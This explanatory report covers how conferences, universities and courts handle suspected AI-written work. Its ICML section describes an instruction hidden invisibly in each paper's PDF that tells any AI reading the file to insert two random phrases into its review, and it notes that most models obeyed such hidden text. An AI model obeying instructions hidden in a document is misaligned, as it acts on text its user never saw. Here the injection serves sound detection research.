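To help separate deceptive from honest AI use, a disclosure statement has to be specific. In *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Aldawsari (2026) objects to yes-or-no declarations because they don't distinguish minor language help from AI use that affects how authors interpret their data, and would require more disclosure for riskier uses.

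Readers may never see some of the AI disclosures that editors receive. Perlis and colleagues report that authors declared AI use in 4.1 per cent of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath and colleagues found AI writing help disclosed in only 0.2 per cent of the journal's published articles. The studies covered different periods, and some of the declarations concerned data analysis rather than writing. Wolfrath and colleagues also searched for the names of chatbots and language models, so they would have missed an author who mentioned only Grammarly. Even so, the difference is large enough to justify checking whether declarations are lost before publication.

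Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a disclosure on file can help an honest author if a detector later flags her paper. But an author who declares that AI translated her paper may reveal that she isn't a native English speaker, and a biased reviewer could hold that against her. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers until they have finished judging the paper.

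## Conferences that rejected papers over AI use

In 2026, two leading machine-learning conferences rejected hundreds of papers over AI use. Rejection was a serious penalty because computer science conferences review full papers, and acceptance at a prestigious one can count for as much as publication in a good journal. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected papers by people who had used AI to review other researchers' work after agreeing not to, while NeurIPS rejected papers that looked too much like AI writing.

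### A ban that reviewers had accepted

ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and relies on authors to help review them. For each paper, authors must nominate one of themselves as a reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other people's submissions in return for having the paper reviewed.

The previous year's conference had banned reviewers from using AI, but past reviewers surveyed in November 2025 were divided. About 40 per cent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred to be allowed to use AI, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025). Only 74 of the 500 people they contacted replied, so the true split could be quite different.

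ICML therefore ran two policies side by side. Policy A banned AI at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it.

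ICML asked 16,824 reviewers which policy they preferred. 16 per cent chose Policy A, 34 per cent chose Policy B and half said they would accept either, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The organisers never assigned Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues). Nearly everyone under the ban had therefore asked for it or said they didn't mind it. The possible exceptions are 486 reviewers who joined late and had to follow Policy A. The reviewing website showed all reviewers their policy and repeated it on every paper.

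Policy A was clearer than many journals' disclosure rules because it banned reviewers from using chatbots at all. The organisers only had to establish whether a reviewer had used one.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

To catch AI-written reviews, ICML's organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF rather than using a detector. The instruction, invisible to a human reader, told any AI processing the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

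The dictionary contains about 14.5 billion possible pairs of phrases (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. The chance of wrongly flagging a review is somewhat higher, because an ordinary review may contain several of the phrases. A review with *k* of them contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. A review with eight phrases therefore contains 28 pairs, and the chance that the organisers drew one of them is about 1 in 500 million. ICML checked roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A. If each contained eight of the phrases, the chance of even one wrong flag would be about 1 in 10,000, which matches the figure Agarwal and colleagues give for the conference.

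Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* and explained why the hidden phrases should be random. A detector that looks for features of style can misjudge the same person every time she writes. Organisers choose the hidden phrases at random, without regard to how anyone writes, so no writing style resembles the evidence.

Choosing phrases from a short list would risk false accusations. Rao and colleagues chose one technical term per paper from a list of 1,000 and found that about 0.4 per cent of ordinary reviews from 2021 contained the chosen term by coincidence. This was close to the expected 0.46 per cent, since the reviews contained 4.6 of the terms on average. At ICML's scale, that would have meant more than 200 false accusations. Rao and colleagues also devised a procedure that sets aside reviews and phrases likely to cause such coincidences.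 It produced no false flags among 10,022 reviews from 2021 or 28,028 from 2024, all from papers without their hidden instructions.

At ICML, a person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it. The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews and removed from the pool 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. Of those caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, so ICML also rejected their 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. Some of the people caught wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

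### The same flag under a permissive rule

The organisers also ran the test on about 34,000 reviews under Policy B. It flagged 2.9 per cent of them, compared with 1.5 per cent under Policy A, but ICML punished nobody for the reviews flagged under Policy B.

A flag proved much less under Policy B, which allowed a reviewer to give the paper to an AI and then have it polish her draft review. If she did both in one conversation, the AI might have inserted the two phrases even though she had followed the policy. Many of the flagged reviewers had probably used AI in ways the policy didn't allow, but it was impossible to tell which ones from the phrases.

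Policy B was also harder to follow. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues found that 36.5 per cent of reviewers under Policy B had used AI in at least one way the policy clearly prohibited, such as identifying a paper's weaknesses. Another common use, checking whether a paper was technically correct, was on neither the permitted nor the prohibited list. Reviewers who admitted to doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known what was allowed.

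### What the ICML test missed

The test works only if the reviewer uploads the PDF, the AI follows the hidden instruction and the reviewer leaves the phrases in. Most leading models followed it more than 80 per cent of the time in trials before the deadline. However, the method was public for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless users.

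Among the respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey, 732 had reviewed under Policy A, and 22.5 per cent of these admitted using AI, even though the survey excluded everyone the test had caught. The test had caught between 4 and 5 per cent of all Policy A reviewers, so if the respondents were typical, it found about one in six of those who broke the ban. The share it caught could well be lower, because the survey attracted unusually conscientious reviewers and some people won't admit a breach even anonymously.

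Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram, the commercial detector, on a sample of reviews. It rated only 52 per cent of the reviews of Policy A papers as human-written. The rest include text classified as a mixture of human and AI writing, some of which may have come from permitted grammar checkers. Pangram's estimate of AI use may be too high and the survey's too low, but both are far above the 1.5 per cent of reviews that the hidden phrases caught.

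ICML chose a test that would miss most offenders but almost never accuse an innocent reviewer. Honest reviewers still gave up a tool that many of their colleagues kept using. One respondent objected that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

It's also unclear how much the ban improved ICML's decisions. The organisers took papers whose authors allowed Policy B and randomly moved a tenth of them to Policy A, the ban. They accepted 27.0 per cent of the moved papers and 26.5 per cent of the others, and average scores were almost identical. In a separate comparison, they randomly assigned some willing reviewers to a policy. Pangram rated 48 per cent of reviews as human-written under Policy A and 35 per cent under Policy B, so the ban changed reviewers' behaviour, but it had no visible effect on scores. This doesn't show that AI-written reviews are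 as good as human ones, because many reviewers under both policies used AI.

Agarwal and colleagues say the reviewers' offence was breaking an agreement, and that they aren't judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. Authors who had asked for no AI may also have objected to strangers feeding their unpublished work into a chatbot, whatever the effect on their scores.

### Co-authors and the penalty

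When ICML rejected a paper because its reciprocal reviewer had used AI in a review, the rejection also penalized every co-author, though some may never have used AI that way or known that their colleague had. ICML didn't accuse the co-authors of anything, so it made no wrongful findings against them.

The reviewers' co-authors had some warning. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who breaks the AI policy may have every submission on which he is an author rejected, whatever its merit. Conferences also have a practical reason to reject papers, since merely removing a reluctant reviewer from the pool would spare him the work he was trying to avoid. But reviewers must keep the papers they judge confidential, so co-authors can't properly supervise them. Some of Kim and colleagues' respondents suggested barring the offender from submitting for several years, which would put more of the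 penalty on the person responsible.

Ben Recht dismisses the exercise as farce in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). He argues that the two policies rested on flimsy surveys, and that next year's reviewers will check a PDF for hidden text before uploading it. He is probably right about next year, but the surveys seem less important, because ICML punished people for breaking a rule they had accepted, however the organisers came up with it. Recht also writes that the conference rejected 800 papers, which is roughly the number of flagged reviews.

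### A detector's score at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new technical results. In 2026 it required these papers to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. Authors also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. According to NeurIPS, the track's chairs then ran the AI-text detector Pangram on about 970 submissions.

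Pangram divides a paper into passages called windows, normally of 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. A paper can therefore score 100 per cent even if people wrote part of every window.

At first, 42.7 per cent of the submissions scored 90 per cent or more. The chairs worried that long windows might exaggerate the amount of AI text, so they tried windows of about 100 words. They also tested both window sizes on ten papers written by ChatGPT.

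| Window size | Submissions scoring 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% | 7 of 10 |

Smaller windows lower scores for two reasons. First, they can separate human text from AI text. If a 300-word passage contains 200 words by an AI and 100 by a person, Pangram may flag all 300 words when it checks the passage as one window but only 200 when it checks it as three, which lowers the score from 100 to 67 per cent. Second, smaller windows give Pangram less evidence, so it misses some AI-written text. With 100-word windows, none of the ten ChatGPT papers scored 100 per cent.

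The second reason explains only part of the drop. If all the submissions in the 42.7 per cent had been like the ChatGPT papers, about 30 per cent of submissions would still have scored 90 per cent or more, but only 12.7 per cent did. Many of those in the 42.7 per cent that scored lower probably mixed human and AI writing or contained reworked AI text.

The chairs chose the 100-word windows and combined the scores with other information.

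| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk rejection, or had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80–90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

Decisions on the 178 papers in the first three rows, 18.4 per cent of submissions, could not ordinarily be appealed. A year earlier, NeurIPS had examined each desk-rejected position paper in two independent passes and was considering a public appeals process.

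The first row's count of 77 papers looks too low, since 12.7 per cent of submissions is about 123. The other 46 or so may be in the second row, which also covers scores above 90 per cent.

The second row is the hardest to defend because it treats a high score on an author's other paper as extra evidence against this one. If a detector mistakes her style for a machine's, it's likely to do so in all of her papers, so the second flag adds little evidence. Someone whose paper scored 82 per cent could also have lost the chance to show her drafts because a co-author had a different paper rejected.

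### How far the chairs' tests support the rejections

Most of the high-scoring papers surely did involve AI. With the longer windows, the share of the track's submissions scoring 90 per cent or more rose from 11.9 per cent in 2025 to 42.7 per cent a year later, and human prose doesn't change enough in a year to explain that. But rejecting a paper fairly also required showing that its authors had used AI for more than copy-editing.

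In one of their two main checks, the chairs ran the detector on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release. None scored 50 per cent or more. A detector that wrongly gave such scores to 1.9 per cent of human papers would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of this result, so the check shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.9 per cent. If everyone in the 2026 track had written without AI, a 1.9 per cent rate would mean about 18 wrongly flagged papers. Larger tests of Pangram make a rate that high unlikely. However, the chairs report this check only for the longer windows, not for the ones they used to reject papers.

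The other check tested more directly whether Pangram would flag permitted uses of AI. The chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had the AI model GPT-5.5 edit it in various ways, such as proofreading, copy-editing and rewriting it. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible results and none of those the chairs considered permissible. By the same calculation, with no flags in ten passages, the true rate of flagging permissible edits could still be up to about 26 per cent.

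A paper was at risk only if Pangram flagged at least half of its windows, and usually 80 per cent, so a few errors wouldn't have mattered. But people tend to edit a whole paper with the same tool and the same instructions. If Pangram misclassifies such editing as AI writing once, it may do so in most of the paper.

Whether a detector flags AI-edited text depends heavily on the exact instructions the AI was given. When Karr and colleagues let an AI freely improve the prose of research abstracts that people had written, Pangram flagged nearly two-thirds of them. Some NeurIPS authors may have given their chatbot a similarly loose instruction and regarded the result as copy-editing. The chairs themselves call the terms of their rule "inherently ambiguous".

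Nobody knows how often Pangram was wrong about the real submissions. The chairs could have estimated this by requesting drafts, with no penalty attached, from a random sample of authors whose papers had high Pangram scores.

### Who has to prove what

The chairs argue that authors should bear the burden of proof. A reader can't tell whether someone who used AI heavily checked every line or none, and volunteer reviewers shouldn't have to find out. The author knows what happened and is the only person who could have kept a record of it. If she chose to let an AI reword her paper, it seems reasonable to expect her to show that the ideas were hers.

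The 123 authors who could appeal had until 15 June 2026 to send a process record. NeurIPS asked for an online version of the paper with its editing history. In that history, the authors had to mark the text before the AI's edits, the text after the largest edit, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work.

This history is better evidence than a detector's score because it shows how the text developed. An author could fake one, but that would take some effort, and the analysis might reveal it. An author who may have broken the rule could also use a real history to win an appeal. For example, an author whose chatbot reworded every sentence without changing the content would meet the standard for appeals, although few people would call that a peripheral change.

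Other honest authors may have found the appeal hard to use. The rule authors saw at submission didn't tell them to keep a version history, and someone who wrote in an ordinary file on her own computer may have had none. Someone who had used no AI couldn't mark the points before and after AI edits. NeurIPS said it might consider equivalent evidence, which would help only if the author had kept some.

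The chairs' argument also doesn't cover the 178 papers without an ordinary appeal, because placing the burden of proof on authors means letting them try to meet it. Letting all 301 sets of authors send a record would have given the chairs more to read, but it would also have shown them how often a score above 90 per cent was wrong.

The 22 papers in the third row raise a different problem. Suppose two papers both score 60 per cent, and one author declared that she used no AI while the other declared that a chatbot copy-edited her paper. NeurIPS would reject the first paper without an ordinary appeal and leave the second alone. A false declaration is a good reason to reject a paper, but if Pangram is wrong about the first author, she loses her paper because she told the truth. The negative control suggests that few human papers would score that high, so most of the denials were probably false.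 But the same threshold applied to authors who declared nothing, and some of them may have thought that copy-editing wasn't worth mentioning.

Appeal results would be the best available evidence of how the scores performed, although they would be imperfect because authors could withdraw their papers instead of appealing. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published any appeal results by early December 2026. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) repeated the numbers of papers affected but didn't report how appeals had gone.

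Editors can also question authors instead of asking for drafts. *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a trial by Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* who helped design ICML's hidden-phrase test. In August 2026 he picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject and invited the authors to discuss them. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Authors discussed the other seven papers with him, but for three of those papers they couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

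The journal still rejected all ten. Because Shah chose papers that were already heading for rejection, the trial doesn't show how well a nervous but honest author of a good paper would do. But a conversation can show whether authors understand their paper, which is much of what the NeurIPS chairs wanted to know, and it doesn't require an editing history.

Individual reviewers can also act without accusing anyone. Those who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems to be mostly AI-generated. The statement doesn't suggest that conferences should reject papers on that evidence alone. The authors may have to wait for another reviewer, but their paper still gets reviewed.

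### False references at ICLR

ICLR, the machine-learning conference where nearly two-thirds of submissions disclosed AI use, allowed authors to write with AI as long as they said so. In November 2025, it announced that it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it, and papers with false content such as made-up references. It would use detectors to pick out papers for a closer look, but would act only if a senior researcher overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence of a problem.

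Most of the concrete evidence was false references. ICLR (2026) describes software that looked up each paper's references in databases and on the web. It often raised false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English, so at least three people checked each paper with flagged references before ICLR could reject it. Authors could also appeal. ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaches of all kinds, but doesn't say how many of those had invented references.

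A false reference is much easier to judge than a style of writing. An author can clear herself by producing the cited paper, and if it doesn't exist, the editor needn't ask whether an AI or a person made it up. ACL, a conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, and treated the citations as violations regardless of who or what had written them.

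But looking for false references won't find most undisclosed AI use. GPTZero searched more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found invented citations in at least 53, about 1.3 per cent, as Fortune (2026) reports. An author who let an AI write her whole paper and then checked the references would have passed this check. ICLR's disclosure rule was therefore much stricter as written than as enforced. Its rule against false content applied equally to authors who had disclosed their AI use.

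ICLR was even more lenient with suspicious reviews. It ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews. When both rated a review as entirely AI-generated, ICLR told the researchers overseeing that paper's review, who could consider this when judging the review's quality. ICLR had warned in November that reviewers who wrote very poor reviews might have their own papers rejected, but its later account mentions only removing repeat offenders from the reviewer pool.

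This approach probably let many people go unpunished. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, counted 15,899 such reviews. Emi's company sells the detector, but it reports that the same software rated none of the conference's 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated. ICLR chose to tolerate some lazy reviewing rather than risk punishing reviewers who had used AI to write up sound judgements of their own.

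### What a prior agreement and a purpose-built test add

ICML's reviewers and NeurIPS's authors had both agreed to a rule in advance, but the NeurIPS rule was easier to break by accident. An author could misjudge what counted as "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", the only AI use the rule allowed, whereas a reviewer who promised to use no AI could hardly misunderstand the promise. A prior agreement protects honest people from being punished for permitted AI use only if both sides can tell what it permits.

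ICML's total ban was clear, but it also forbade harmless help. Letting people choose their policy reduced this problem, because most reviewers who depended on AI could avoid the ban. A journal or a university could offer a similar choice, perhaps between writing without AI and writing with it while keeping a full record. Some people would still choose the ban and break it, as at least a fifth of ICML's surveyed reviewers did.

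The hidden phrases dealt with the other kind of mistake, concluding that someone used AI when she didn't. With them, ICML could calculate its error rate before accusing anyone, without knowing how its reviewers write. NeurIPS had to estimate its error rate from other people's papers and a handful of edited passages.

NeurIPS couldn't simply have copied ICML's test, which depends on the enforcer supplying a document that a cheat will give to an AI. Conferences send papers to reviewers, but authors start with their own ideas and files, so there is nowhere to hide the phrases. A teacher could hide them in an essay question, but if the course lets students ask a chatbot to explain the question, the phrases might turn up in notes that a student was allowed to make. A blind student's screen reader might also read the hidden instruction aloud, and she could follow it in good faith. The teacher would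 need to ask the student about the phrases before drawing any conclusion.

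## University misconduct cases and court rulings

Universities usually decide misconduct cases in private, so the fullest accounts of how a detector's score leads to a penalty come from cases that students took to court. Judges in these cases mostly ask whether the university had a reasonable basis for its decision and gave the student a fair chance to respond. They seldom decide whether AI wrote the work.

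### A score of 100 per cent at Adelphi

In November 2024 Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in an essay for a world civilisation course. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100 per cent. Marber (2026), the judge who later heard the case, describes what happened next in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*.

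Newby denied that AI had written the essay. According to the professor's report, he also said that he had used Grammarly. Both statements could be true, because Grammarly can correct grammar or write text. Whether Newby had broken a rule probably depended on which he had asked it to do. His written objections included results from two other detectors, Grammarly's own and ZeroGPT, which both gave the essay a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written. These results didn't disprove the score of 100, since detectors can miss AI text, but they were a good reason to look for other evidence.

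On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer wrote to Newby that the professor had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or the university would block him from registering for courses. The next day the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to study the file and make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

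Newby appealed, objecting that he had not had a fair hearing or an adviser of his choice. Two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

In January 2026 the court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline and step in only if a decision has no rational basis or the university didn't substantially follow its own rules. Marber found against Adelphi on both grounds. The professor's email had undermined the accusation the whole case rested on. Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser and a meaningful opportunity to be heard, but Newby had no adviser and the officer hadn't considered his detector results. Newby's appeal also went to the person who had made the original decision, so it wasn't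 the real appeal that Adelphi's rules promised.

The court criticised Adelphi for ignoring the two detector results in Newby's favour, which suggests it didn't consider all detector results worthless. It didn't rule detectors inadmissible or decide who wrote the essay. Steptoe, a law firm that advises universities, cites the case in recommending that they treat detectors as screening tools and not as proof. That advice is sensible but goes further than the judgment. *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026), by the law firm LCW, is closer to what the court held. It recommends that someone who wasn't involved in the original decision hear the appeal.

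Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. The formal penalty was only a workshop, but she feared a second accusation could get him expelled. The family had also asked for a tuition refund and costs, but the court did not grant either in its order.

### Thousands of referrals at one Australian university

Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the broadcaster ABC. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that a deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated". Broadley wouldn't say how many students the university had wrongly accused, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation,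 and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence.

ABC also obtained emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. A paramedic student whose essay had scored 84 per cent on the detector asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Staff may have pursued such cases for months before anyone senior dismissed them, in which case the dismissals weren't immediate.

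Australian Catholic University's own guidance was better than this. *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told lecturers not to refer a student on the detector's score alone, and listed other signs to look for. Some of these are useful, such as invented references or a very short editing time. Another was an absence of typing errors, but a careful student with a spell checker would also make few.

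The students ABC interviewed said they had to prove their innocence. Integrity officers asked them for typed and handwritten notes and internet search histories. Broadley says the university no longer does this. A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for the university to clear her, while her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was one reason she missed out on a graduate job. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025, after finding it ineffective.

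Some later accounts exaggerate the case. *How Australian Universities' War on AI Cheating Became War on Trust* (2026), an opinion article, claims that the university wrongly accused 6,000 students and that 90 per cent of the cases were overturned or unsubstantiated. ABC reported about 6,000 referrals for all kinds of misconduct, 90 per cent of which concerned AI. The university disputes that total, but if it dismissed a quarter of 6,000 referrals, it dismissed about 1,500.

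The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Broadley said that AI accounted for about half of the confirmed breaches. If only 10 per cent of referrals concerned something other than AI, and these accounted for the other half, then at most 20 per cent of referrals can have led to a confirmed breach. Another 25 per cent were dismissed, which leaves more than half unexplained. The 90 per cent figure for AI referrals may be too high, or staff may have referred some students for AI use and then found them guilty of ordinary plagiarism. The share of AI accusations that failed could therefore be well above or below a quarter.

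Even an accurate dismissal rate would not give a detector's false-positive rate, because it leaves out all the essays that nobody questioned. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 essays in a year and lecturers refer them all. Students wrote 500 of them without AI, and investigators dismiss exactly those 500 cases. The dismissal rate is 25 per cent. The false-positive rate is 1 per cent if students handed in 50,000 human-written essays that year, and 0.1 per cent if they handed in 500,000.

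Investigators dismiss cases against some guilty students for lack of proof, and they record breaches against some innocent students who give up and accept the penalty. The number of dismissals could therefore be higher or lower than the number of innocent students accused.

### Cases that schools and universities won

In *Harris v Adams*, a Massachusetts case, a Turnitin flag led a school to much stronger evidence. Two pupils at Hingham High School had written a script for a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Their teacher said she had told the class that they could use AI to brainstorm topics but not to write their notes or script. After Turnitin flagged parts of the script, she looked at its editing history (Levenson, 2024, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The history showed large blocks of pasted text and that one of the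 pupils had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while others in the class had spent seven to nine hours.

The script also cited books that don't exist, including one by a "Jane Doe". According to the school, the pupil admitted pasting in text generated by Grammarly. The school gave him a Saturday detention and zeros for the notes and draft script, but let him start the project again. His parents sued to clear his record and raise his grade.

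The boy's family argued that the school's handbook didn't mention AI. Judge Levenson pointed out that it banned the "unauthorized use of technology", and that the boy had attended a lesson on when to use AI and how to cite it. In November 2024 he refused to order the changes the family wanted while the case went on, finding that the school could reasonably conclude the boy had cheated. He also doubted that courts should second-guess teachers over penalties lighter than suspension. LCW's *Court Upholds Public School’s Discipline for Student’s AI Use* reports his concern that an injunction might encourage lawsuits over routine discipline. The ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue, according to Hingham Anchor's *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*.

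A short editing time would have been weak evidence by itself, because a pupil might write in another program and paste in the finished text. But an English teacher had told pupils in writing to do all take-home essays in the assigned document and not to paste in work from elsewhere. The boy said he thought the instructions applied only to English. Even so, the school had more reason to draw conclusions from the editing history than a school that had never told pupils where to write.

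The University of Minnesota won a much more serious case without relying on a detector. It expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over alleged AI use in an August 2024 exam that allowed class materials but not AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, describes a formal hearing in which Yang had an advocate and both sides could question witnesses. The panel pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's answers and to inconsistencies in Yang's testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. In February 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion, finding that substantial evidence supported it.

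Yang had also sued in federal court, which dismissed the case in October 2025 without prejudice, meaning he could file it again. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* reports that the court found he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and a right of appeal. Some of his other lawsuits were still open in February 2026.

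Yang had a far better hearing than Newby, but leaving out the detector didn't necessarily make the evidence reliable. In the test by Isley and colleagues, experienced admissions officers wrongly suspected about a third of human-written essays. Yang's graders had more evidence than style alone, and one had compared his answers with an AI program's. But the panel only had to find it more likely than not that he had used AI. If a university expelled students whenever a panel was just over 50 per cent sure, nearly half of those expelled could be innocent.

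Courts outside the United States have also sided with universities. In December 2026 the Delhi High Court upheld penalties against four engineering students at Delhi Technological University who had used AI to seek answers during exams. The university had cancelled all their end-of-term papers and given them F grades. According to NYOOOZ's *Delhi High Court backs DTU penalties after four students used AI* (2026), the court distinguished using AI to obtain answers from merely having a phone. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with invented references.

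### False references in three Dutch cases

A false reference is strong evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show what. In the summer of 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for education cases in the Netherlands, ruled on three students whose work contained errors typical of AI. The court reached different conclusions about them, according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*.

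A marketing student at the University of Groningen admitted that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the bibliography of his finished thesis. He said this had introduced errors into the bibliography, and he produced an earlier version without them. The university still found fraud, because the thesis cited three sources that were missing from the bibliography and that the university believed AI had invented. The judge searched for the three sources online and quickly found a suitable match for each. He ruled that the student had been careless, which might justify a lower mark but not a punishment for fraud. According to a decision by the university's appeals board, in what appears to be the same case, the examiners had wanted to exclude the student for a year.

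A student in Rotterdam lost her case after submitting no AI declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another. Her master's programme allowed AI only if students handed in a declaration listing their prompts and what they had used from the answers. Short of time, she had let AI compile her bibliographies, and it had invented some of the entries. She argued that the main text was accurate, but the judge considered the bibliography a full part of the work. Because the programme required disclosure, the university could rely on the missing and incomplete declarations and didn't have to prove that she meant to deceive anyone.

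The third student, from Maastricht, denied using AI at all. She blamed the wrong titles, years and page numbers in her literature reviews on haste, a poor internet connection and incomplete notes, and said she had dyslexia and other conditions. She gave the court her notes, but the judge couldn't find the errors in them. He acknowledged the lack of conclusive evidence but ruled that fraud was the best explanation.

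The Council of State says universities must establish AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", a much stricter standard than the one in Minnesota. It's debatable whether the Maastricht case met it. The best available explanation can still leave plenty of doubt, and a student working from memory could make mistakes that weren't in her notes. But dyslexia wouldn't normally make someone get so many different details wrong, and the student had offered the notes as her proof.

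Cursor's *Judge* reports that the same court had earlier decided to treat Dutch university sanctions as educational measures, not punishments. The court acknowledged that students would lose some legal safeguards as a result, but said others would replace them.

### What lawsuits leave out

Many disputes end without a judgment on the evidence. A University of Michigan student sued in February 2026 after the university put her on probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay for using AI in course papers. She has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders, and alleges that instructors could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for signs of AI use. According to the magazine Reason, a judge ruled in July that she couldn't sue anonymously, but didn't address whether the discipline was lawful. Students who sue may therefore have to make public both the accusation and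 a diagnosis.

Other students have won within their universities. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work. Assuming the university also restored her grade, its decision resolved the matter in her favour without a court.

A family in Palo Alto, California, dropped a lawsuit over an essay that a teacher allegedly said had been flagged as 76 per cent AI. The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated* reports that the boy had moved to another school. The family may have had a weak case, or a strong one that they didn't want to spend years pursuing.

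A student at the University of Twente in the Netherlands won an internal appeal over an essay for which he had used ChatGPT, but the Council of State ruled that the appeals board didn't have to pay his legal costs, according to Waning, in *Council of State*.

These cases can't show how often universities punish innocent students. People are more likely to sue if they have money, face a serious penalty or think they can win. Students who were cleared have more reason to talk to journalists than students who cheated. Universities often can't or won't give their side. Adelphi, for example, told Newsday that it doesn't comment on individual cases.

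A court ruling for or against a student doesn't establish whether the student was guilty. Newby won mainly because of how Adelphi handled his case. The state court in Yang's case reviewed whether the university had treated him fairly and had substantial evidence, but didn't decide for itself whether he had used AI. A university could learn more about its wrongful findings by having a second panel judge a random sample of its upheld cases without seeing the detector's score or the first verdict. If the panels often disagreed, that would suggest many wrongful findings, but agreement wouldn't rule them out, because both panels could make the same mistake.

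### Switching off the detector

Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. Curtin University, in Western Australia, disabled Turnitin's on all its campuses from 1 January 2026. Curtin's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) presents this as a way to foster trust and make assessment fair and secure. In its guide for teachers planning assessments, the university says more bluntly that nobody can reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work.

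The best commercial detectors are more accurate than that suggests on ordinary, undisguised prose. But Curtin's position is easier to defend if the question is whether a student broke a rule, because no detector can determine that.

Removing detection software doesn't end suspicion of AI use. After ACU stopped using its detector, students kept posting complaints about accusations. In September 2025, one wrote that the university thought AI had made up a heart rate in an assignment, and asked how else a heart rate could be written. Without a detector, teachers may rely more on their own sense of what AI writing looks like, which could be less accurate and is harder for a student to challenge.

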